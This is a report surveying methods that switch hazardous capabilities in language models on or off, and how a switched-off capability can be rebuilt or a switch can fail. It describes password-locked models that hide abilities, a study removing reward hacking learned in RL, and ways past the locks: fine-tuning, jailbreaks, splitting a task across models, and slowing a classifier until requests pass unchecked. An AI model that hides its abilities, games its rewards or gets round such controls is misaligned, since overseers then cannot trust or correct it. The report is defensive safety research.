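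The adapters in these experiments add a capability when attached, whereas the unlearning adapters described earlier remove one. The developer first trains a core model without the special subjects, then freezes it and trains a low-rank adapter for each subject. This switch therefore fails closed if the software does not attach the adapter. GRAM also fails closed if the server does not hold the module's weights. A developer could also delete the dangerous modules before releasing a model to the public.

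An early abstract of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, reported that modules preserved capabilities better than adapters did. The July paper found the two about equal in its main test with four subjects. It also found that the shape of the removable part hardly matters. Low-rank modules trained by GRAM's rules behaved like GRAM's usual modules, and small MLPs added after pretraining behaved like adapters.

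GRAM did better than adapters when several subjects were on at once. Virology performance stayed the same when all four modules ran together, although training had never activated more than one at a time. With all four adapters attached, the model got worse in every category. Either method could work for an operator who gives one customer virology and another nuclear physics, but modules are better for a customer who needs both. Adapters are much easier to add to an existing training process, though they may do less well if the specialist training text exceeds the 40 million tokens used here, because a low-rank adapter has limited capacity.

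Both methods also allow settings between on and off. The operator multiplies the module's output by a number t from 0 to 1:

h_out = core(h_in) + t · module(h_in)

As t increased, the compute ratio for that subject rose steadily to about 1, while general performance stayed flat. For virology, the ratio reached 0.98 with GRAM and 0.95 with an adapter. An operator could use this to give a partly trusted customer some of a capability, although halving the model's ability to predict virology text may not halve the customer's ability to do something dangerous with it.

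### When half the labels are missing

GRAM's advantage over filtering is clearest when labels are incomplete. Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million weights after deleting the labels from half of the data. Filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabelled half as general text. For that half, GRAM kept every module on and updated every weight, relying on absorption to store what the model learned in the right module.

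GRAM's compute ratio on the special subjects was 0.60 when all of them were switched off, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Its ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. The team had to shrink the modules to get this result, so a developer could not use one design for both cases without further tuning.

This matters because a developer can't label trillions of tokens perfectly. But the team deleted labels at random, so every kind of virology text still had labelled examples. A real classifier is more likely to miss whole kinds of text, such as virology in a novel or a forum post. A module trained only on research papers might absorb these less well, and Roland and colleagues list such errors among the questions still to study. The earlier result with 20 routed virology tokens gives some reason for optimism, since the removal there extended to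 text with no labels.

### Other modular designs

Several other groups have built models with removable parts for different reasons. *FlexOlmo* (2025) lets organizations train experts on private data without sharing it, and an operator can leave out any organization's expert when the model runs. *EMO* (2026) trains a model whose experts form groups by subject without labels. The paper proposes, as future work, excluding the groups for gambling or adult content from services for children. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), developed at the same time as GRAM, isolates large numbers of individual facts instead of a few broad subjects.

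Gradient routing can also target behaviour. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used removable adapters to isolate and then delete a habit of cheating on tasks during reinforcement learning, in models of up to eight billion weights. This removes the behaviour but not the knowledge behind it.

### From predicting text to a working assistant

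Neither SGTM nor GRAM has yet been shown to stop a capable assistant from doing a dangerous task. The experiments on both measured how well models predict text. Models that predict text better usually perform better on real tasks, but a model might predict virology papers poorly and still answer the few questions that matter to an attacker. Rathi and Radford came closer to a practical test by testing their filtered models on medical exams.

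GRAM's models were also only pretrained. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the fine-tuning that a commercial model needs would strengthen or weaken the separation. The core may come to depend on the modules if the developer fine-tunes with all of them on, but if they are off during fine-tuning, they may no longer work with the core when the operator switches them back on. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

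Modular models also have the problem of interconnected knowledge, since much of what a person needs to know to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing could isolate a narrower set of abilities than filtering and so leave more of biology intact, but they accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on the same knowledge. The drop in medicine and chemistry under SGTM is a small-scale example.

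Even a perfect module works only for subjects the developer chose before pretraining. An operator that discovers a new danger in a deployed model would have to wait for the next model or, as *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes, add a removable part to the existing one.

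## Can a switch be added to a model that is already trained?

Researchers have tried two main ways to add a switch to a trained model. One is to move the knowledge behind the capability into new parts that the operator can remove. The other is to leave that knowledge in place and train the model to use it only when a secret key is present.

### How a mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts

REX (short for "relocating into removable experts") adds removable parts after pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* introduced it in October 2026 for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers have a router and many small MLPs (the experts) instead of one large MLP. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix with one row per expert, which gives every expert a score. Only the K experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their results:

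y = sum of gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x) over the K chosen experts

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and the weights gᵢ add up to 1. Suppose K is 2 and four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. The top two run with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, because each weight is proportional to e raised to the score. If the operator sets the top score to minus infinity, the experts that scored 1 and 0.5 run, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. The layer still produces a normal result, so an operator can leave out an expert without breaking the model.

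The REX team, at Shanghai AI Laboratory, worked with three open models. Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 have 40 layers with 256 experts per layer, and Gemma 4 has 30 layers with 128 per layer. All three run eight experts per token in each layer. Ordinary training does not tie an expert to a subject, so such a model's knowledge of viruses is spread across many experts and the attention blocks, which process every token.

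### Moving the knowledge into new experts

The team first runs hazardous and general text through the model and counts how often the router picks each expert. In every layer, it then copies the eight experts picked most often on hazardous text relative to general text. The comparison is needed because the experts picked most often on hazardous text are mostly ones picked often on all text. The team also shrinks the weights of the original experts to 30–70% of their size so that they compete less with the copies. Setting those weights to zero would have severely damaged the model's general ability.

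The team then trains the model further on a mixture of hazardous and general text, masking the gradients as in SGTM so that hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text only the original ones. The software also prevents the new experts from running on general text. The routers learn from both kinds of text, and all other weights stay fixed. Unlike the shared weights in SGTM, the original experts already hold the hazardous knowledge, and they gradually lose it because they now train only on general text. In four of the six experiments, the team kept the new experts fixed after copying them, so all the separation in those experiments came from changes to the original experts and the routers.

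Two extra loss terms steer the router. One penalizes it if the new experts receive less than 75% of the weight on hazardous text (65% for Gemma 4) or more than 2% on general text. But an expert with a tiny weight still runs, so the other term acts on the ranking:

max(0, δ − (s − h))

Here h is the highest score of any new expert, s is the lowest score that would still get an original expert chosen, and δ is a margin of 0.1. The term reaches zero only when every new expert scores at least δ below s. After training, the new experts received 65% to 76% of the weight on hazardous biology text, compared with 17% to 27% before. The team had far less cyber text, and on it the new experts received only 35% to 47% of the weight.

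The team then removes the new experts and their rows in the router, and stores them separately. On Intern-S2, this lowered the WMDP biology score only from 83.4% to 64.3%, because the original experts retained some of the knowledge and the fixed weights had not changed. The team therefore finishes with a light round of unlearning with RMU, which lowered the score to 29.6% and accounted for about 35 of the 54 points lost. To restore the capability, the operator puts the stored experts back into the RMU-treated model.

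An operator can also switch the new experts off without deleting them, by setting their scores to minus infinity while the model runs. The team compared this with deleting them in two of the cyber experiments, and the WMDP and MMLU scores agreed to within half a point. A provider could therefore probably host the model both with and without the new experts using one set of weights.

### REX on three models

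The table gives WMDP scores in per cent. The fine-tuning in the last two columns used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, from which the team had removed life-science material.

| Model and subject | Original | New experts on | New experts off | Off, after fine-tuning | RMU alone, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 → 78.3 |
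| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 37.4 → 82.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 29.2 → 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5, cyber | 57.6 | 46.5 | 28.2 | 27.3 | 27.5 → 40.6 |
| Intern-S2, cyber | 58.9 | 52.8 | 26.3 | 29.8 | 35.7 → 51.2 |
| Gemma 4, cyber | 50.8 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 26.8 → 35.7 |

On Qwen3.5, switching off the new experts removes 87% of the biology accuracy above chance. The effect depends on which experts are removed. Removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2, before the cleanup, lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 78.9%.

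The team compared REX with nine unlearning methods, including RMU, NPO and gradient ascent, all trained on the same texts. Before fine-tuning, REX had no clear lead. Excluding methods that wrecked the model, as gradient ascent did every time, REX had the lowest WMDP score in three of the six experiments and was within five points of the lowest in the other three. After fine-tuning, it had the lowest score in all six. It beat the next-best method by 20 to 33 points in biology but by only 1.5 points in the cyber test on Gemma 4.

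Part of that lead exists because the team fine-tuned the model before taking out the new experts, so taking them out also removed much of what the model had relearned about the hazardous subject. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but someone who downloads the reduced model cannot. When the team fine-tuned the reduced Qwen3.5 directly, its biology score rose to 63.0%. That is still well below the 78.3% for RMU, but the model had regained about 60% of its lost accuracy, even though the fine-tuning was not an attack. Intern-S2 reached 55.0% even when the experts were taken out after fine-tuning, which left it with about half of its original margin above chance.

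Most of the collateral loss falls on neighbouring subjects. The biology removal lowered Qwen3.5's overall MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%. Its score in ten biology and health subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its combined score in all other subjects fell by less than three points. In the cyber experiments, scores in four computer science subjects fell by between 15 and 23 points. A medical student or a programmer would notice losses of that size.

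The loss on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, is harder to explain. In the cyber experiment on Gemma 4, switching off the new experts lowered the score from 63.1% to 53.6%. The original model had scored 71.4%. Fine-tuning recovered most of the loss, raising the scores to 72.1% with the experts and 69.9% without them.

Switching the experts on does not fully restore the original model either. Intern-S2 with its new experts scored 61.9% in biology, and fine-tuning raised this to 78.6%. The original model scored about six points higher after the same fine-tuning. An operator who wants to restore the original service exactly also has to keep the original checkpoint.

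### Passwords in the prompt

REX works only on models that have experts, whereas a key works on any language model because it requires only further training. The trainer shows the model two versions of the same request, one with a secret string and one without, and rewards a different answer to each.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of such a switch, built for a different purpose: to test whether safety testers could uncover an ability that a model was hiding. The researchers trained a strong model to give its best answer when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Without the password, a programming model with seven billion weights wrote code about as badly as a model with one billion.

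Fine-tuning easily recovered the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of it, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one subject also unlocked others, even when each had its own password. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples, which was still not many. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their models resist jailbreaks, so the models are poor evidence of how well a more careful lock would resist prompts alone.

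Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the idea for access control in *SudoLM*. Their key was a string of ten random tokens in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's message. They trained the model to prefer a detailed answer to a medical question when the key was present and a refusal when it was absent. A version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights chose correctly between answering and refusing in 99.8% of the medical tests, and its MMLU score fell by just over one point.

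The models also refused every time Liu and colleagues tried a wrong key. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ keys of that length, so an attacker is unlikely to guess the right one. A leak is far more likely, since every authorized user has to hold the key. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and two other limits. The key is fixed, and there are only two levels of access, so a pharmacist and a virologist would unlock the same knowledge.

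### A key that only the server can insert

Token Inoculation doesn't give anyone the key. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, July 2026) describes the method, which relies on a special token, here called the marker, that the operator's server can add to the model's input. Users of a hosted service send text and never need the marker. When an authorized person asks a question, the server places the marker at the start of the model's answer.

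Training has two stages. In the first, the model is trained on more biology text, with the marker in front of each hazardous sentence. To find those sentences, Lee, Han and Yun compute a direction, much like a steering vector, from clinical terms such as "patient" towards laboratory terms such as "plasmid". A sentence gets the marker if its vector points far enough in that direction. At the setting they chose, this marked 40.5% of the sentences in a hazardous biology collection. The method is crude. For example, in an article about the Epstein-Barr virus, it marked an ordinary immunology sentence about which immune cells control the infection.

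The second stage is fine-tuning on 2,000 hazardous questions, each followed by the marker and then the hazardous answer. For 500 of these questions, the model is also trained on a version without the marker, followed by a refusal. About 7,000 ordinary examples help preserve its general ability. The model is never trained to produce the marker, so it should not write the marker itself.

Lee, Han and Yun taught a model the hazardous answers it should withhold, because a model trained only on refusals refuses too much. When they left out those answers, Qwen2.5-14B got 1.9% of the WMDP biology questions right, but its general-knowledge score fell from 79.7 to 47.9. With Token Inoculation, the WMDP score fell from 79.2% to 17.9% and the general score only to 74.2. The 17.9% is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong, so it cannot be used in the formula for the share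 removed and does not measure what the model still knows.

Their explanation is that a model can refuse more precisely if it can work out the answer it would otherwise give. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge under the marker also confined their refusals more closely to hazardous questions. The rank correlation was 0.54 over 24 runs, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

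The general score covers only biology, virology and the subjects outside science and engineering, and it understates the loss. In a test with the chat format a real service would use, accuracy on MMLU's biology questions fell from 89.6% to 66.4%, and the model refused a fifth of them. The method also worked less well on some other models. On Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, the WMDP score fell only to 30.2%, while the general score dropped from 71.9 to 56.2.

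The marker works well as a switch. When the server inserted it, Qwen2.5-14B answered 80.4% of the hazardous questions correctly, slightly more than before training. When a user typed it into the question, the model refused 88.8% of the hazardous questions, compared with 86.3% when the marker was absent. The marker's effect depends on its position, so a service that lets developers write the opening words of the model's answer would have to remove the marker from them.

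The lock can also be combined with further training. Lee, Han and Yun added a round of refusal training on jailbreak prompts to a version that writes out its answers. That version then answered only 1.3% of the hazardous questions correctly without the marker and 43.6% with it, which is about the same as the unaltered model.

### Wrong answers that are still useful

Unlike a wrong letter in a multiple-choice test, a wrong written answer can still help an attacker, because it can describe a real procedure with quantities and materials. Lee, Han and Yun therefore gave each model the WMDP biology questions without the four options. They had three language models judge whether each response contained detail that could help someone produce or enhance a biological hazard, and counted a response as usable if at least one judged that it did.

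| Method | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Hazardous questions refused | Responses with usable detail | Virology questions answered correctly | Virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.7% | 0.5% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3% | 87.9% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| Refusal training only | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 8.4% | 0.4% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
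| NPO | 2.5% | 0.0% | 16.9% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

The problem is clearest with NPO. After it was applied, the model gave almost no correct answers, but one response in six still contained usable detail. On the 142 questions whose correct answers the judges considered dangerous in themselves, 39% of the responses after RMU or NPO were usable, compared with 8.5% after Token Inoculation and 89% from the original model.

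A low multiple-choice score can thus overstate the protection that unlearning gives. This applies to REX too, because its final step is a round of RMU and its team measured hazardous knowledge only with multiple-choice questions. However, the figures for usable detail are rough, because the judges were language models without reference answers to check against, and nobody tried the procedures.

In the same test, the model trained with Token Inoculation also refused 30.1% of the harmless virology questions from MMLU. Still, a refusal does not mislead a student as a confident wrong answer from an RMU model might. An operator who cared only about preventing hazardous answers would do better with plain refusal training, which let through about half as much usable detail but refused nearly half of the harmless virology questions.

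### Locks and keys outside the prompt

An operator that already knows who its customers are may not need a key in the model's input. For each subject, *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) trains an adapter that makes the model refuse requests about it. When a customer logs in, the software attaches the adapters for every subject the customer may not use. Attaching took about one second and detaching took 0.02 seconds on one graphics chip.

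To make the refusals robust, the team repeatedly searched for the small change to the model's activations that was most effective at making it answer, then trained the adapter to refuse despite that change. Using several adapters at once made the model refuse everything, sometimes by repeating the word "sorry". The team solved this by limiting the combined adapter's strength in each layer to that of the strongest single adapter, or slightly less.

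The tests covered mathematics, database queries, summaries and general knowledge, because Locket is meant for selling features separately. The models scored zero on every locked subject and lost at most seven percentage points on the others. Jailbreaks succeeded at most 5% of the time against the adapters, compared with 12% to 97% of the time against password-locked versions of the same models, which the team trained for comparison. The count favoured attackers, because any response without a phrase such as "I cannot" counted as a success. Locket has not yet been shown to achieve the same results on a subject like virology, where locked and permitted questions are much more similar than mathematics and summaries are.

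A key can also be a rearrangement of the weights. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes models with a secret list of which attention heads and MLP units to swap between layers. The swaps affect about 5% of the weights. The model works normally in its public arrangement, and applying the swaps reveals an extra ability. For a model with 650 million weights, the list is about 13 kilobytes.

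Unlike a password, this key held up against fine-tuning. El Feghali and colleagues trained a model with 180 million weights to recite 400 invented biographies only in the keyed arrangement. Acting as an attacker, they then fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of the biographies. The model learned that half, but the attack recovered nothing about the rest. Even an attacker with 90% of the correct swaps recovered almost nothing. The team tested only three kinds of attack, all on very small models, and offers no proof of security.

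Nobody can add such a key to a finished model, because swapping the model's parts destroys what it has learned. Both arrangements have to train together from the start. If one step in 20 includes the keyed arrangement, pretraining takes about 5% more compute.

### Taking the knowledge out or locking it in

All these methods leave the knowledge in the running model. With Token Inoculation, the same weights serve the public and the authorized users, and only trained refusals keep the public from getting hazardous answers. A jailbreak that bypassed the refusals could in principle reach everything the marker unlocks, and with the marker the model scores 80.4% on the WMDP biology questions. Lee, Han and Yun assume that attackers never get the weights, and they recommend the method as one layer among several.

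With REX's new experts switched off, a jailbreak can reach only what the remaining weights contain. Qwen3.5 scores 32.4% in that state, but a jailbreak may be able to recover more, because RMU mostly hides knowledge and the same model scored 62.9% before the cleanup. No prompt can switch the experts back on, because the software that runs the model controls them independently of the user's text.

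The key works better when the operator wants the capability back. The marker restored all of the accuracy on hazardous material in Qwen2.5-14B, whereas REX's new experts restored only part of it in Intern-S2. Both methods also reduced performance in neighbouring subjects. Biology lost about 20 points in each case, though the tests and models differ too much for a close comparison.

Both methods need little enough training that an operator can apply them after a danger is discovered. Moving cyber knowledge into new experts took at most about 12 million tokens, and Token Inoculation used 15,000 documents and about 9,600 fine-tuning examples. But the operator first needs a good collection of hazardous text on the new subject.

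A key offers little protection if someone steals the weights from the server, because the thief can insert the marker or fine-tune the refusals away. Masked experts are no safer, since they sit in the same memory as the rest of the model. REX protects them from theft only if the operator has physically removed them and stored them on another machine, and the operator must then reload them to switch them back on.

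## Can the capability be rebuilt from what is left?

Even if a switch works as designed, the model may be able to rebuild the capability. Suppose an operator uses the switch to remove a model's knowledge of virology, and no jailbreak can recover it. The model can still read what a user pastes into the conversation, reason from the science it has kept, exchange work with other systems and look up its own notes. Any of these may bring back part of what the switch removed.

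### An ignorant model that can read

Data filtering allows the cleanest test of whether a capability can be rebuilt, because a filtered model never learned the subject. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They flagged any document that contained at least two keywords from a list based on papers about hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, or 8% to 9% of the total, while milder versions used a classifier to keep the harmless ones. Even the most compute-intensive version added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

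The team first repaired the WMDP biology test, because always picking the longest answer got 46% of the questions right. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered one 24.4%, which is about chance. Part of the filtered model's score on the multiple-choice version therefore probably came from skill at taking such tests. Its MMLU score was 43.2%, compared with 44.9% for the unfiltered model.

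The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, more than ten times as much as the best defences applied after training. Each attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so a lack of computing power would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

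Filtering did not help when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. The team had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Given the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's activations on hazardous text, made a filtered model resist answering even when it had the abstract, because they act whether the information comes from training or from the prompt. But no combination of defences held when the attacker fine-tuned the model and also supplied the abstract.

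This test measures reading comprehension more than expertise. Finding an answer in one paragraph is far easier than planning months of laboratory work from many papers, and a model without the background knowledge might fail at the planning. But the models tested were weak by current standards, and a stronger one would get more out of the same papers.

An agent with a search tool can look up the papers. Switching off knowledge may therefore also require switching off search, and every user would then lose an ability that has nothing to do with biology. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search can find the material, people could find it without the model, so the model adds little. That argument is fair for a single fact but weaker for an agent that can read and compare a thousand papers overnight. Even with search blocked, a user could paste in the text, so the operator would still need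 a classifier on the input.

The same result suggests another kind of switch. An operator could host a model that knows no advanced virology and control the capability, without changing the model, by connecting it to a virology database only for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues mention this as an advantage of filtering for hosted models.

### Inferring a fact from scattered evidence

A filter can remove every document that states a hazardous fact and still leave many that hint at it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models can put such hints together. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between well-known cities and five places identified only by number, such as "City 50337". Each place had about 5,000 examples, all using known cities at least 2,000 km away. Afterwards the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about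 its country and food. No single example contained the answer, and the model did not write out any reasoning before giving it.

A filter that judges one document at a time cannot catch evidence of this kind. But the inference was unreliable. In another task, the model had to identify unnamed mathematical functions from their inputs and outputs, and it never learned some of them. Thousands of clean measurements of the same place are also much better evidence than ordinary text is likely to contain about a fact that someone has tried to remove. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were given. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites later work in which models could infer and describe the behaviour that their fine-tuning was teaching them.

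### What reasoning models can work out

Newer models can reason at length before they answer, which gives them another way to recover missing knowledge. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested this on 20 classic algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They made three models with 4 to 12 billion weights unlearn one algorithm at a time, until 90% to 96% of each model's answers to test questions revealed nothing about the algorithm. Then they gave the model a programming problem that called for the missing algorithm. The model could run its code, and a second copy of the model commented on each failed solution.

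The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the share of the 20 algorithms that the model recovered at least once.

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% (50%) | 38.8% (65%) | 72.5% (100%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% (30%) | 13.3% (45%) | 46.6% (80%) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% (55%) | 40.5% (70%) | 73.2% (100%) |

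The two Qwen models are the same size, but without hints the "Thinking" version, which reasons at length, succeeded more than four times as often as the other. Reasoning may not explain the whole gap, because the other version was already worse at programming before the unlearning.

Without hints, nine of the algorithms were not recovered by any model. Of the 12 that a programming website rates as easier, 11 were recovered by at least one model, but no model recovered any of the six rated hardest. Zhao and colleagues treat these recovery rates as a rough upper limit on what such models could invent, since unlearning leaves traces that may have helped. That limit does not apply to an operator with a much larger model.

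Models that never saw a subject have done worse. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on English text from before 1931. They showed it a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write others. It succeeded only with one-line programs and small changes to the examples, such as changing a plus sign to a minus to turn a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it. Success rises slowly as such models grow. The filter was imperfect, because the model had still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Some of what such models appear to work out may therefore come from text that the filter missed.

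Researchers disagree about how far this will go. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models can deduce consequences from premises but cannot form new premises when data are scarce, as Einstein did for general relativity. Four months later, AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers the refutation a real conceptual advance, although it drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature. Even if Zahavy is right, his argument gives an operator little reassurance, because the science around the gap is still in the model and rebuilding a known result therefore rarely takes a new theory of the world.

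The kind of knowledge probably matters more. A model can derive an algorithm through logic and test its attempt in seconds, but people have to learn by experiment how a particular virus behaves in a particular animal. Derivation should therefore be a bigger threat to a switch for cyber skills than to one for laboratory biology, where an attacker would still need the data.

### The objection to GRAM

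On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Roland and colleagues' summary of GRAM asked whether the method stays useful once models can learn continually and derive any missing knowledge. The reply was that the same question applies to data filtering and that both methods remain useful. In the reply's example, a user feeds an advanced model huge amounts of virology, and the model derives instructions for a weapon from it. If the model is hosted, its developer can monitor what enters the conversation and step in before the model answers. The attack also takes more computing power, because the model has to process perhaps millions of extra tokens.

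This is a good answer for hosted models, but it relies on a monitor, which can miss things like any classifier. The module helps by forcing the attacker to bring in material that the monitor might detect. With released weights there is no monitor, and the attacker only has to pay for the extra computing.

The reply deliberately covers only knowledge supplied in the conversation. It does not cover a model that keeps learning after release, or one that works out the answer from general science when nothing in the prompt is suspicious. The second case gets worse as models improve, and Roland and colleagues' larger models were already better than their smaller ones at the removed subjects.

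### Splitting the work between two models

A user can take the blocked part of a job to another system and leave the rest with the restricted model. After a break-in at Hugging Face, the company turned to an open model in this way for a good purpose.

The combination can be much stronger than either model alone. Take an invented job with ten steps, two of them in the blocked subject. The restricted model completes each ordinary step 95% of the time and each blocked step 5% of the time. A weaker model without restrictions completes any step 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chances of finishing the whole job are:

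- restricted model alone: 0.95⁸ × 0.05² ≈ 0.2%
- weaker model alone: 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%
- both, each doing the steps it is better at: 0.95⁸ × 0.6² ≈ 24%

The eight ordinary steps may each look harmless, so a classifier is unlikely to block them. But the user has to know how to divide the job and whether each result is good enough to use in the next step, which a beginner often won't.

The algorithm tests suggest that a second system is far more useful if it supplies the missing method than if it only points out mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found that when a stronger outside model commented on the failed attempts of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, its success rate rose from 20.5% to 36.6%. It still recovered only half of the 20 algorithms, whereas step-by-step hints let it recover all of them at least once. Switching off a capability in a better model therefore protects much less if an open model already has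 the method.

### Notes from an earlier session

Many assistants save notes about a user's work and add them to the prompt in later conversations, so a filtered model should be able to use them much as it uses a pasted abstract. A user could build up material over weeks, in portions too small to attract attention. If an agent summarized a set of virology papers before the operator switched off virology, the summary is still in its notes afterward.

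An operator therefore has to apply the switch to saved notes and files as well as to the model. One way is to run the input classifier on everything that software adds to the prompt, much as Fable 5's classifiers check saved memory.

A model that learned continually by updating its weights would pose a different problem, closer to fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted fine-tuning well, but an operator would have to retest the model repeatedly, because its weights would no longer be the ones that passed the first test.

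### Vaccines and pathogens

The capability is easier to rebuild by any of these methods when the removed knowledge is closely related to knowledge the model has to keep, which researchers call entanglement. Vaccine work is the usual example, and Roland and colleagues open their paper on GRAM with it. People who develop a vaccine need to know how the pathogen grows, how it enters cells and which changes make it weaker or stronger. Someone who wanted to use the pathogen as a weapon would need much of the same knowledge. The two differ mainly in what they intend to do with it, and no set of weights in the model corresponds to that intention.

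Harmless and hazardous biology are hard to separate even in tests. When O'Brien and colleagues measured the harmless biology knowledge that their filter should leave intact, they had to leave out MMLU's virology questions because these overlap too much with WMDP's questions on hazardous biology. WMDP includes questions on viral vectors, the altered viruses that carry genes into cells in some vaccines and gene therapies, so a model that fails those questions is less useful to a vaccine laboratory.

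Anthropic describes entanglement as a deeper open problem for both filtering and GRAM, and Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible by any method. An operator then has to decide how much to remove. If it removes only the most dangerous facts, a capable model may work them out from related biology. If it removes the related biology too, vaccine developers lose the model's help. A model that reasons better can work out more of what was removed, so removing enough for one model may not be enough for its successor. The operator can find out only by testing each new model in degraded mode with the relevant papers in the prompt, search switched on and plenty of time to reason.

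## What happens when the switch itself fails?

The system that keeps a capability off can fail even if nobody tries to rebuild the capability. A server may crash, a new setting may reach only half the machines, or a detector may respond too slowly. Whether the capability then comes back depends on how the switch works.

### What state a fault leaves

A switch fails closed if the capability needs an extra part to work, so virology stays off if its module fails to load. It fails open if the block needs the extra part, so skipping a steering step turns virology back on. The table applies this rule to the main mechanisms. Entries with no source in the last column are inferred from the design, not taken from reported behaviour.

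| Mechanism | Fault | Resulting state | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoked credential | The agent's software crashes or restarts | Closed | Reasoning |
| Permission check on tools | The check gives no answer | Closed if a tool call needs a "yes", open if only a "no" stops it | Reasoning |
| Classifier that lets unchecked requests through | Outage or delay | Open | Microsoft |
| Classifier that holds unchecked requests | Outage or delay | Closed for every subject | Reasoning |
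| Fallback model | Overload | Closed, because the refusal stands | Anthropic |
| Activation steering | The software skips the step | Open | Reasoning |
| Unlearning or refusal adapter | The software does not attach it | Open | Reasoning |
| Server that holds only unlearned weights | Crash or restart | Closed, as far as the unlearning works | Reasoning |
| Module that adds the capability | The software does not load it | Closed | Reasoning |
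| Masked experts in the running model | The mask is missing | Open | Reasoning |
| Marker that unlocks the capability | The server does not insert it | Mostly closed (86% of hazardous questions refused) | Lee, Han and Yun |

Even the switches marked "closed" can open by mistake if someone loads the module for the wrong customer or issues the agent a new key.

Microsoft's Azure cloud service uses a classifier that fails open to check requests and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to the documentation as of November 2025, a request still goes through if the classifier is down or too slow, and the response includes an error message that the content was not filtered. The whole system fails closed only if the developer has programmed the application to discard every answer with that message. An attacker who found a way to slow the classifier down could also get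 past it.

Whether a system fails open or closed is often a setting. Extreme Networks' *server-unreachable*, a manual page for equipment that filters websites, lists "block" and "pass" (the default) as the options for when the classification server doesn't respond.

Vendors have a reason to prefer failing open. Suppose a classifier is down 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If the service fails open, anyone who notices can use the restricted capability during those hours. If it fails closed, nobody can use the model for anything, because without the classifier the service can't distinguish a request about viruses from one about recipes. A compromise is to send all requests to a weaker fallback model until the classifier recovers. For steering and adapters, the server can check that the vector or adapter is in place before each answer and refuse to run without it.

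Faults that leave the capability on are hard to notice because users still get their answers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, points out that refusals are also easy to miss, because they arrive as successful responses and monitoring for errors does not detect them. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals separately. An operator could use the same count to detect a failed classifier, because refusals would suddenly fall to zero. The operator could also send a forbidden test request every minute and raise an alarm if the model answers.

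The guide also warns against relying on a shared flag or global toggle, which can stop matching what the software is doing. It advises developers to put the fallback setting in each request instead. If that setting is wrong, the user only misses the weaker model's answer, because the classifier still blocks the request. With a capability switch, however, any server that missed the change would keep offering the capability.

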